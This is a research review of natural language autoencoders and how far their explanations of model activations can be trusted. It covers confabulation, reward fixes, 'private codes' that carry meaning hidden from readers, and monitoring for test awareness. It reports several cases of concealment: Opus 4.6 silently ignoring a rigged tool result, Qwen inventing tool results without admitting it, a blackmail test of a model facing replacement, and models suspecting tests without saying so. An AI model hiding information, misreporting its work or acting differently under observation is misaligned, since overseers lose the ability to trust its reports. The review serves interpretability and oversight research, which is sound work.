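The most direct remedy for false claims is to have a judge penalise them. The same researchers took attention-pooling NLAs that had finished their 500 iterations and trained them for 50 more with an extra term in the reward:

$$r' = r + \beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

Here $r$ is the reconstruction reward and $s$ is a score from 1 to 9 that Opus 4.8 gives for the explanation's accuracy. Opus checks claims about the text against the text, and claims about what comes next against four sampled continuations. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.0213 so that this score would account for about half of the variation in the reward. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, and results got meaningfully worse on only one other evaluation.

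The researchers had first penalised false claims throughout training, which led to vague explanations like the one of the Korean-language event. For a short music listing tagged "indie, folk, psychedelic", the standard NLA described a do-it-yourself indie music blog in Washington DC. The supervised NLA described a "music listing involving release or artist context with informal update elements", which is so vague that it is hard to call false but is not very useful.

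An AV would learn to write like this if adding details lowered its average score. Suppose a correct detail earns one point, a wrong one loses one point, and a vague statement does neither. If 24% of the AV's details are right, as in the Opus 4.6 NLA, each detail loses 0.52 points on average, so the AV scores better by leaving details out. For details to raise the score, a correct one would have to earn more than three times what a wrong one loses. If the judge only penalises errors, adding details can never raise the score.

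*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the problem in general terms. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so a reward for truth alone can be satisfied without saying anything. The paper proposes measuring how informative a claim $c$ is by how rarely it is true:

$$I(c) = -\log \Pr[c \text{ is true of a random activation}]$$

A claim true of every activation scores 0, and one true of one activation in a thousand scores 6.9 nats. The paper also suggests adding a term to the training objective that compares the true explanation with false but equally specific ones. An AV couldn't do well on this term by being vague, because a vague explanation is consistent with both the true explanation and the false ones.

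Opus's instructions for the short final phase partly discourage vagueness by giving almost no credit for true but uninformative statements. By then the AV has also learned from reconstruction to include specifics, and 50 iterations leave little time to unlearn this. Vagueness, as scored by Opus, rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

Results got worse only on the evaluation for injected concepts, and the method itself may be the cause. The judge rewards claims that agree with the text and its likely continuations, but an injected concept is in the activation and not in the text. An AV trained to keep to what the text supports may also stop reporting information found only in the activation, which is what makes NLAs interesting. Lek and colleagues chose not to supervise with the source text because they expected this kind of bias.

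Opus 4.8 also graded the evaluation, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from learning what Opus accepts. Testing on new documents can't rule this out, because Opus would make the same mistakes there. The vagueness scores come from Opus as well.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* rewards the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also appear in the source text, which avoids using a language-model judge. Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE stayed at about 0.42. But the string match doesn't check how the names are related, so "Bob lent Alice a book" gets full marks when Alice lent the book to Bob. An AV can also raise its score by leaving out names it isn't sure of.

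The post also checks the explanations without using the reward's own measure. Ordinary reinforcement learning more than doubled FVE, but ten language-model judges preferred the resulting explanations to the earlier ones only 54.5% of the time, which could be chance. They preferred explanations from the NLA trained with the new reward 83.6% of the time.

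## Can an explanation reconstruct well and still be false?

If a good reconstruction required true statements, an NLA that started out writing false ones would have to stop writing them to reach a high FVE. Zhang and Turner tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by changing only the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start.

### Starting from altered summaries

In the mildest version, every summary ended with a sentence adapted from the Roman senator Cato the Elder, saying that Carthage must be destroyed. This presumably does not reflect Qwen's views. After the warm start, the AV reliably added the sentence to its explanations, but it stopped entirely within the first 100 of 780 reinforcement learning iterations. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it gave the AR no information, and it used up part of a 150-token limit.

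In the second version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing an unfinished list to Carthage's merchant networks. Carthage still appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 iterations and in 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 explanations mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed fondness for it.

In the third version, Claude had to make false statements that were still related to the text. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and Claude's summary said the craft originated in Portuguese fishing villages. But Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when everything else was wrong.

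Zhang and Turner then had Claude Opus 4.8 grade explanations of 1,000 new texts. They call a claim *plausible* if it is true of the text.

| Warm-start summaries | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries almost caught up in FVE, though 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning doubled its FVE but raised its share of plausible claims by less than one percentage point.

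Zhang and Turner suggest two possible reasons, which could both be right. The first is that a few correct words are enough for good reconstruction. Earlier work had found that the last paragraph of an NLA explanation, which covers the final token, matters far more for reconstruction than the other paragraphs. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

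The second explanation is that the false statements vary with the text in a regular way, so the AR can learn to decode them. One test passage was a blog post about strength training that broke off at "manual exer". The NLA trained on false summaries described a book about exercise programs for rehabilitation and correctly gave "exer" as the last fragment. The book doesn't exist, but an AR can infer a lot about the activation from "exercise" and "exer". The example also suggests that 0.7% understates what a person could learn from these explanations, since Opus probably gave little credit for a correct word inside a false claim.

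The AV's loss after the warm start was 1.43 on the false summaries and 1.39 on the ordinary ones, so the false ones were almost as easy to predict from the activation. This fits the second explanation, although losses on different kinds of text aren't strictly comparable, and Zhang and Turner say they don't understand the result.

The robustness they found is therefore limited to content unrelated to the activation, like the Carthage sentence. Training removes such content because it wastes tokens. A false statement that changes with the activation is useful to the AR, so training does not push the AV to remove it. The penalty that keeps the AV close to its warm-started version may also have preserved the false statements, though it didn't preserve the Carthage sentence.

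So the accuracy of an ordinary NLA depends partly on the accuracy of its first summaries, and the final FVE wouldn't show that those summaries were false. In this experiment, the FVE right after the warm start would have shown it. But Zhang and Turner tested only one small model with 20,000 documents, and a larger NLA might recover better from false summaries.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto, in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much a reconstruction depends on each claim in an explanation $z$. A language model changes one claim $c$ and leaves everything else as it was, which gives a new explanation $z_{\neg c}$. The AR then reads both versions. The drop in the reconstruction score is

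$$\Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

where $\tilde r$ is the cosine corrected for chance. Dingeto calls a claim *grounded* if the drop is larger than a threshold $\tau$. The term describes only how the AR responds, so a grounded claim can be false and an ungrounded one can be true.

The audit covered 1,517 specific claims about web text, all written by Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Very few of them contributed to the NLA's average score of 0.84:

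| Threshold $\tau$ | Grounded claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

The result depends heavily on careful editing. The first editor model Dingeto tried made valid changes only 68% of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made claims look about seven times as likely to be grounded. The model used for the table, a version of Gemma, made valid changes 99% of the time.

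Dingeto considers 2% a lower bound because the reconstruction score isn't very sensitive. In a control experiment where the activation was known to contain a topic, the score detected it only 28% of the time. If the audit misses grounded claims at the same rate, the real share at the middle threshold would be about 7.5%, which is still small. NLA explanations are also repetitive. The one for the rabbit couplet mentions a rabbit in nearly every snippet, so changing a single mention may have little effect on the score while the others remain.

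The number seems to be low mainly because the activation contains few specifics. After correction for chance, linear probes on single activations recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy, compared with 18% for the *gist*, or overall meaning, of the text. The AV often has to guess a name or a number, and the AR learns to treat such guesses as unreliable. Reading a later layer would help only a little. For 316 false claims, Dingeto applied Qwen's output layer to the activation and checked whether the true word was among the top 50 candidates. It was for 0.6% of the claims at the layer the NLA uses and for 10.1% at layer 27.

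Dingeto also used two methods to train the released NLA to write more grounded claims. Both raised the training reward, but the audit found no improvement. The AV had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

In a draft paper, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï shows geometrically why a false claim can cost so little. One explanation made nine claims about a conversation, including that it concerned trademark compliance. A rewritten version said "copyright" instead of "trademark" and was otherwise identical. Across explanations, changing one token turned the reconstruction by an average of 1.6 degrees. The reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the true activation, and the movement was almost at a right angle to this existing error. For a movement $\delta$ at exactly a right angle, the new error $\theta'$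 is given by

$$\cos\theta' = \cos\theta\,\cos\delta$$

With $\theta = 22°$ and $\delta = 1.6°$, the new error is about 22.06 degrees. The increase of 0.06 degrees matches the average that Denamganaï measured for versions with one false claim. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. An explanation of a different conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees.

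So the AR reacted more when a true explanation was reworded than when a false one kept the original wording. Truth may still have a small effect. The original explanation scored higher than a version with one false claim 60.2% of the time, compared with 48% to 51% for six kinds of mechanical word swap, which needn't make any claim false. But the 60.2% comes from only 35 conversations, and its 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%.

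### Private codes

The AR can also depend on a false claim. To study this, Dingeto trained small language models on stories built from a template, so the correct content of every explanation is known. A program picks each story's name, place, object, activity and ending independently from short lists of words. The activation comes from a point after the first three and before the last two, so it can't contain the activity or the ending.

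In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The AV wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror, and that she would go on to paint and find a shell. This explanation had a reconstruction score of 0.94. Changing each word in turn gave these results:

| Detail | In the story | In the explanation | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
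| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The AR depended on three wrong words and hardly used the one correct word. It must have used "market" as a sign of something in the activation other than Mia being at a market. "Paint" is an even clearer case, since it supposedly describes an event that the model hadn't reached yet. These words had acquired new meanings while the two models were trained together, which Dingeto calls a *private code*. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs, across two kinds of story.

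Neither a human reader nor the AR that helped to create a code can recognise it in an explanation. Dingeto therefore trained a second AR that never saw the original pair's explanations. Between 53% and 89% of the claims in coded positions were grounded with the original AR, but only 8% to 23% were with the independent one. True claims stayed grounded with both, so the independent AR wasn't simply worse at the task. Results were similar when the independent AR's training descriptions used different sentence patterns and a different order of details.

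Codes seem to develop where the AV can't easily read the content it is supposed to describe. When Dingeto trained the target models so that a linear probe could recover chosen details perfectly, new NLAs stated those details correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in five runs. Missing information only partly explains the errors in the standard runs, because in the second kind of story, probes could recover some details 55% to 72% of the time, while the explanations stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

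### Do released NLAs use codes?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for *steganography* in the Claude NLAs, meaning information that an explanation carries beyond its ordinary meaning. They paraphrased explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their snippets. Each change caused only a small drop in FVE, and the drops didn't grow during training. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, but condensing also removes ordinary information.

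Dingeto found much the same with the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Mask function words | 0.72 | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle all words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

In Denamganaï's experiments, a typical paraphrase by a model outside the pair moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's explanation. About 5% of the paraphrases moved it by more than a quarter of that distance, although a judge considered their meaning unchanged. The model that wrote the paraphrases was itself a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it may share some tendencies with the NLA. Shuffling the words moved the reconstruction by 15.2% of the distance. This did less damage than Dingeto found, perhaps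 because the texts and measures differ, but in both studies shuffling did more harm than paraphrasing.

These tests are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or formatting. They wouldn't necessarily detect the code in the story about Mia, because a faithful paraphrase or a French translation still places her at the market. An independent AR would be a better test, but Dingeto reports that comparison only for the synthetic stories.

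The claim-by-claim audit helps fill this gap. A word that works as a code has to be grounded, since changing it would worsen the AR's reconstruction. Only 2% to 4% of the specific claims in the released Qwen NLA's explanations were grounded, so codes that use single names or facts are probably rare in them. This argument depends on the audit being sensitive enough to detect grounded claims, and it doesn't cover a code spread over many words.

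Zhang and Turner's NLA is more likely to use a private code, because its AR was trained alongside an AV whose statements were almost all false. Testing an AR trained on ordinary explanations could show how much of the 0.68 depends on private meanings. If that AR reconstructed the activations about as well from the false explanations, they would have to contain enough correct words and themes for any reader to use.

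### Deleting true and false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations by the Opus 4.6 NLA and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Both differences hold on average but are noisy for individual texts, so the researchers consider the AR only a weak check on any single claim.

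This need not contradict the finding that hardly any specific claim matters, because deleting a claim removes more information than changing it does. For example, an explanation might claim that a text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong. If a researcher replaces "Jungjong" with the name of another Korean king, the explanation still conveys Korea, history and royalty. Deleting the whole claim may remove all of that. The deletion test also included claims about themes, while Dingeto's audit covered only specific claims.

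True claims could also seem more important because a larger share of them are about themes. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 24% of claims about details. Suppose that deleting any theme raised the error by 0.05 and deleting any detail raised it by 0.01, so that a claim's truth had no effect on the AR. With 100 claims of each type, deleting a true claim would still raise the error by 0.039 on average, and deleting a false one by 0.023, which would make true claims look 1.7 times as important. Comparing true themes with false themes, and true details with false details, would avoid this problem.

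Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion results similarly. They argue that if the reconstruction score measured truth, a related false claim would raise it no more than an unrelated one. A score that measured closeness to the activation would produce the order that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, because true claims are usually the closest and related false claims are closer than unrelated ones.

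These results are compatible if the score mostly tracks the gist. A paraphrase, a translation, or an explanation with one wrong detail keeps the gist. Masking the content words destroys it. False summaries that stay near the topic preserve enough of it for an AR to learn from, particularly if they quote the last word.

"Gist" has to include more than a topic label, though, because in *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* swapping all the specifics at once lowered FVE more than rewriting the topics did. One name hardly matters, but a whole set of names can indicate a language, a region and a genre. Quotations near the end of an explanation can also reveal the text's final words, which Zhang and Turner found especially useful.

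### Picking out an activation and describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem goes beyond false details. They imagine an explanation that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part *identifies* the state, because it helps the AR produce the right vector. The second part *characterises* the state by saying what it does in the model. If the first part is enough to produce the vector, the score stays the same whether the second part is true, missing or replaced with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

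In an intervention experiment, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated a feature for Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature hadn't stood for Texas in the computation, the experiment could have shown this. A reconstruction score, by contrast, could be equally high for "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State", although only the first phrase shows how the model got from the question to Texas.

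Šekrst and Geld's argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment. Denamganaï's results support part of it. An explanation with one false claim was enough to find the right activation among 40 in 94.9% of cases, compared with 95.0% for the original explanation. But "trademark" and "copyright" are both claims about the conversation, so in Šekrst and Geld's terms they belong to the identifying part. The experiment shows that even this part can contain errors that barely affect the score. Neither this experiment nor the deletion experiment tests claims about what the model is doing.

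Šekrst and Geld overstate their case when they conclude that the score is completely insensitive to characterising claims. The word "sorry" could appear when a model is softening bad news or when it is quoting an apology from a novel. If the two activations differ, a clause about softening bad news helps the AR tell them apart, and the AV earns a higher reward for including it when it applies. Šekrst and Geld accept in a footnote that characterising words can change the reconstruction. Their narrower point still holds, because the AV is rewarded for moving the reconstruction closer to the activation, and a false account that moved it equally close would earn the same reward.

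The two parts are also hard to separate in practice. For the rabbit couplet, the explanation's prediction that the verse would end with "rabbit" both helped identify the activation and described what the model was about to do. But the evidence that the model was planning the rhyme came from the experiment that steered it towards "mouse", and the reconstruction score alone couldn't have provided that evidence.

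### How to check an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA explanations for their themes and put little weight on single details. This suits training that rewards the gist, but even claims about themes are often false. Šekrst and Geld want researchers to publish the share of false claims alongside FVE. They would treat that share as a lower bound on the error rate for claims about the model's processing, which are harder to check.

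A claim deserves more trust if it appears in the explanations of several nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. This makes sense if the AV makes up missing details afresh each time, while information in the activations persists from one token to the next.

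An AV can also repeat a claim regardless of which activation it is given. Immediately after the Carthage warm start, for example, the AV would mention Carthage at every token of every text. A reader can check for this by running the NLA on unrelated texts and seeing whether the claim appears there too. A reader who requires repetition may also miss something important that the model represents at only one token.

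Generating several explanations and keeping the most truthful one helps much less. When Dingeto had a judge choose the best of five, the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%.

The strongest check uses a method that doesn't involve the NLA. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and used it instead of the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced how SAE features contributed to the answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and they influenced its answer more strongly than the tool's output did.

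The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not planned to deceive. That reading relies on the repetition check, and the SAE analysis supports only the part about the precomputed answer.

For claims about what a state does, Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the clause and running both versions through the AR. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the clause, and readers should treat the clause as unverified. If it does change, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether the behaviour changes as the clause implies. They should also try a random vector of the same size, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their experiment with rewarded and penalised numbers, because any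 large enough change to the activation can alter what a model writes.

Šekrst and Geld point out that independent checks are hardest to find for the claims that matter most, such as a claim that a model is pursuing a hidden goal. Unless researchers trained the goal into the model, they have no known answer to compare an explanation with, and steering can't show that "goal" is the right word for the state.

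## Do explanations reveal more than the text the model has read?

Even a true explanation is of little use if a researcher could have learned the same thing from the transcript. An activation carries a lot of information about the text that produced it, so an explainer can infer roughly what the text was and describe that. The explainer is also a language model, and it can add knowledge of its own. If a text mentions Lionel Messi and the explanation mentions Argentina, the target model may have linked the two, or the explainer may have recovered the name from the activation and added the country itself.

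To find out whether an explanation adds anything, researchers have to compare it with what someone could work out without it. Different comparisons rule out different things:

| Comparison | What better results from the explanation rule out | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The target reads the same text and answers | that researchers could simply have asked the target | a stronger reader might do as well |
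| A stronger model reads the same text | that a careful reader could have inferred the answer | the explainer may have supplied the answer from its own knowledge |
| Copies of the target with different secrets read identical text | that the text or the explainer's general knowledge gave the answer | ordinary models may not leave such clear traces |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues include none of these comparisons in their five evaluations of the Claude NLAs.

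### Recovered text and borrowed knowledge

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information *privileged* if researchers can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. (This is a separate question from whether a model explains itself better than another model does.)

They went back to questions that earlier studies had used to show that explainers work, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B each explained their own activations, either through Patchscopes or after training on the LatentQA data. For comparison, the same models answered from the text alone. The average shares of correct answers were:

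| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Same model reading the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The activations gave no advantage over the text. Li and colleagues then showed that an explainer could recover the text from the activations. They trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, and had another copy answer the questions from the reconstruction. The second copy's scores also averaged 0.64. Questions like these therefore can't show whether an explainer gets anything from the activations beyond the input text.

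To separate the target's knowledge from the explainer's, the researchers taught Llama facts about invented people, such as their country and favourite food. When the facts fitted the stereotypes associated with each name, the LatentQA explainer named the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when they used made-up names and countries. With activations from the model trained on the shuffled facts, the explainer's answers matched the stereotypes more often than they matched what the target had learned.

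Li and colleagues also taught made-up facts to the explainer but not to the target. The explainer answered correctly 27% of the time on average, compared with 24% in a similar test where both models had learned the facts. If the explainer had been reading the facts from the target, it should have scored clearly higher when the target had learned them. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful explainer should have scored zero when the target had not, but that is too strict. Each question had at most ten possible answers and the explainer had learned them all, so guessing alone would get 10% or more.

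The target's activations may not have contained much for these methods to find, though, since a linear probe trained on them got only about 25% right. These experiments also tested older methods on 8B models and did not include NLAs.

The secret-word experiments by Torrielli and colleagues are better evidence that NLAs can reveal more than the text the model has read. The fine-tuned copies received identical prompts, so the explainer could not have distinguished them using only the text and its general knowledge.

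Activation oracles are especially prone to repeating recovered text, because much of their training consists of predicting the tokens near an activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* uses the term *text inversion* for cases where an oracle paraphrases text it has decoded from the activation and appears to have read something deeper. Text inversion explained many apparent successes of the released oracles for Qwen3. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers pressed for details, the oracles confidently made them up. Arya Jakkli's post about the work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, mentions some signal on tasks close to the oracles' training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes training data chosen so that an oracle can't answer by recovering the text. Training on this data modestly reduced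 vagueness and hallucinations.

NLA explanations also sometimes quote the source word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that an NLA can't copy the whole input, since an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and many of the training texts are longer. But an NLA doesn't need the whole input to guess what a text is about and draw conclusions from that. They accept that the AV could in principle infer things that the activation doesn't encode.

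### Predicting what a prompt edit will do

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of explanation with a strong reader of the transcript. It introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies to real users and edits the prompts to find the cause.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script with a function `randomNum(max, min)`. Gemma wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When an agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, Gemma made it in only 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had caused the mistake.

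Experiments like this provide questions with known answers. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the transcript and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers kept edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points as true cases, and edits that changed it by at most 15 points as false cases. The false cases are plausible because an agent had thought each edit promising enough to try.

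Opus could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with written feature descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other companies' models in place of Opus. The scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
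| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three models, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. Opus did no better when it had ten calls or more token positions per call, or when it got the NLA's explanation of every token at once on short transcripts. The tools also didn't help when the target was Qwen3-8B.

Opus did make some use of the tools. In one transcript, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA's explanations mentioned this trick at every token and never mentioned decompilers. Opus concluded that Gemma had memorised the association, and correctly predicted that it would repeat the mistake without the surrounding code.

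In another transcript, Gemma had to look up a Twitch channel that the user hadn't named, and chose "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated tool. The explanations listed famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't change its choice. Opus had leaned towards the right answer when it saw only the transcript.

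The explanations usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge read the NLA explanations that Opus had requested and look for statements that one caused the other. The judge found such statements for only 3 of 479 true cases. Weaker clues appeared in 47% of true cases and 30% of false ones, but most of this information was already in the transcript available to Opus. Adding the clues to Opus's estimates improved AUROC by 0.001.

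Reading the NLA's output also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on cases where the edit had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on cases where it had one.

This comparison favours the transcript in two ways. In every true case, the cause is in the prompt, because an edit to the prompt changed the behaviour. Opus 4.8 is also far more capable than Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B, so it may detect from the text alone whatever these models detected. The result is weaker evidence about causes that aren't visible in the text, or about targets as capable as their readers. It's also unclear how much the tools could have helped, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

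Still, Karvonen and colleagues consider failure here a bad sign for harder cases. Researchers most want these tools when they can't run the experiment, and they'd then have even less to check the output against.

The activations may not contain the necessary information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests the same about its test with misleading hints, which also concerns what an edit would change. The connection between cause and behaviour could instead be in the model's weights, or in the activations in a form that current tools miss.

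Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effects of edits on its own replies. It became about as accurate as Opus, but a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen did equally well, so there was no sign that Qwen had inside knowledge of its own behaviour. Li, Guo and colleagues had found an advantage from inside knowledge with the same two models, in their narrower test with hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or may need more data to appear across such varied behaviour.

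### Suggesting a cause

NLAs might still be useful for suggesting causes that researchers then check by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that researchers need an NLA to suggest causes. They took four of Anthropic's case studies, described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, both models named the cause from the NLA paper among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

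The people who wrote these descriptions knew the answers, so their wording may have helped. In two of the cases, researchers had the idea before they used the NLA. An earlier study had found that Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. When Opus 4.6 kept giving an answer that its own reasoning contradicted, Anthropic's researchers already suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer.

The foreign-language case is stronger. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. In the Russian transcript, they mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious clue in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

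A reader who stopped at the same point would have had little reason to think of Russian. The pattern led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Opus 4.5 included this cause in its first three guesses in only six of ten attempts, the lowest result in the test. Even when it did, the researchers would still have had to work out which of the three guesses was right.

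### Things a model knows but doesn't report

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* includes a direct comparison with the text. The researchers, Bazzani and Mossing, chose three facts that could help a model predict the next word but that an assistant has probably not learned to report:

- the age group of a blog's author
- which of three periods between 1700 and 1920 a book comes from
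- which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay speaks

Qwen3-8B tried to identify each writer's native language, either from the text or from an NLA's explanations of four to eight randomly chosen activations. It did better with the explanations for almost every wording of the questions. If the explanations only restated the text, it should have done worse with them, because a summary based on a few activations should contain less information than the text. The result suggests that Qwen detects signs of a writer's native language even when it can't name the language if asked.

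Another possibility is that the AV, itself a copy of Qwen, does better only because it has had more training in describing style and genre. To check this, researchers could give another copy the same training with texts instead of activations. If that copy did as well as the AV, the advantage would come from the training.

A more capable reader needs the explanations less, as Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing didn't test Opus with both the text and the explanations, so it is unknown whether the explanations would have helped it. The experiment shows that researchers couldn't have got the same answers from the text alone by asking Qwen, but they might have by asking a better model.

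Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether explanations reveal that a model has made something up. They gave Qwen clerical tasks, such as checking the status of a licence, and a tool that didn't work. They kept the cases in which Qwen invented a result without admitting it. A judge then looked for signs in the explanations that Qwen knew the result was false, and found phrases such as "mock license records". Anyone who read the whole transcript could see that the tool had failed, so the explanations showed more than Qwen admitted, but not necessarily more than a reader could infer. The results also varied too much between training runs for the researchers to use this test to compare NLAs.

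When a model has to answer a mathematics problem immediately, its reasoning isn't in the text. Other researchers tested three of the NLAs that Anthropic released on about 900 such problems from competitions for school pupils. On a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the explanation of Gemma 3 27B's last activation before its answer included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. Most explanations were less clear. Some mentioned a sensible method or number, but few contained a coherent solution, even for the 123 easiest problems.

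The explanation in the slope example could also be a reconstruction. An explainer that recovers the problem and predicts the answer can fill in a textbook method for getting from one to the other, whether or not the target model used it. That would be easier when the answer is right, and the explanations did tend to look more coherent for right answers. The transcript alone isn't enough to tell, because it contains no reasoning to compare the explanation with.

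### Does the model suspect a test?

Anthropic uses NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the researchers check whether it blackmails him. In one transcript, it didn't, and its written reasoning mentioned no suspicion of a test. But an NLA explanation of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

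Anthropic found such signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never voiced suspicion in that test. The rate was 26% for problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% for ordinary conversations. It exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the rate changes when it should. They compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and added vectors to the activations to push the model towards or away from suspecting a test. The rate changed as expected in all three experiments, although several of the differences for rewritten prompts were too small to distinguish from noise.

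The first two experiments don't rule out that the NLA is only describing the text. Tests look different from ordinary conversations, and some explanations name SWE-bench, whose format an informed reader would recognise. A separate Claude model often judged the rewritten prompts more realistic from the text alone. An NLA that recovered the text and described it as test-like would give the same results, regardless of how Opus 4.6 interpreted the text.

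Adding a vector is more convincing because it changes the activations without changing the prompt. The rate rose or fell as intended in all six evaluations, including multiple-choice questions where the model never expressed suspicion. This shows that the NLA responds to something in the activations besides the prompt, but it may still be unable to tell a model's own suspicion from a test-like text when no vector is added.

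Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the rate at which NLA explanations show suspicion only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test. On the blackmail test, the explanations showed suspicion less often than the model's own words did. The researchers generated explanations for only 50 randomly chosen tokens in each long reply, and even tokens next to an open statement of suspicion had explanations that didn't mention it.

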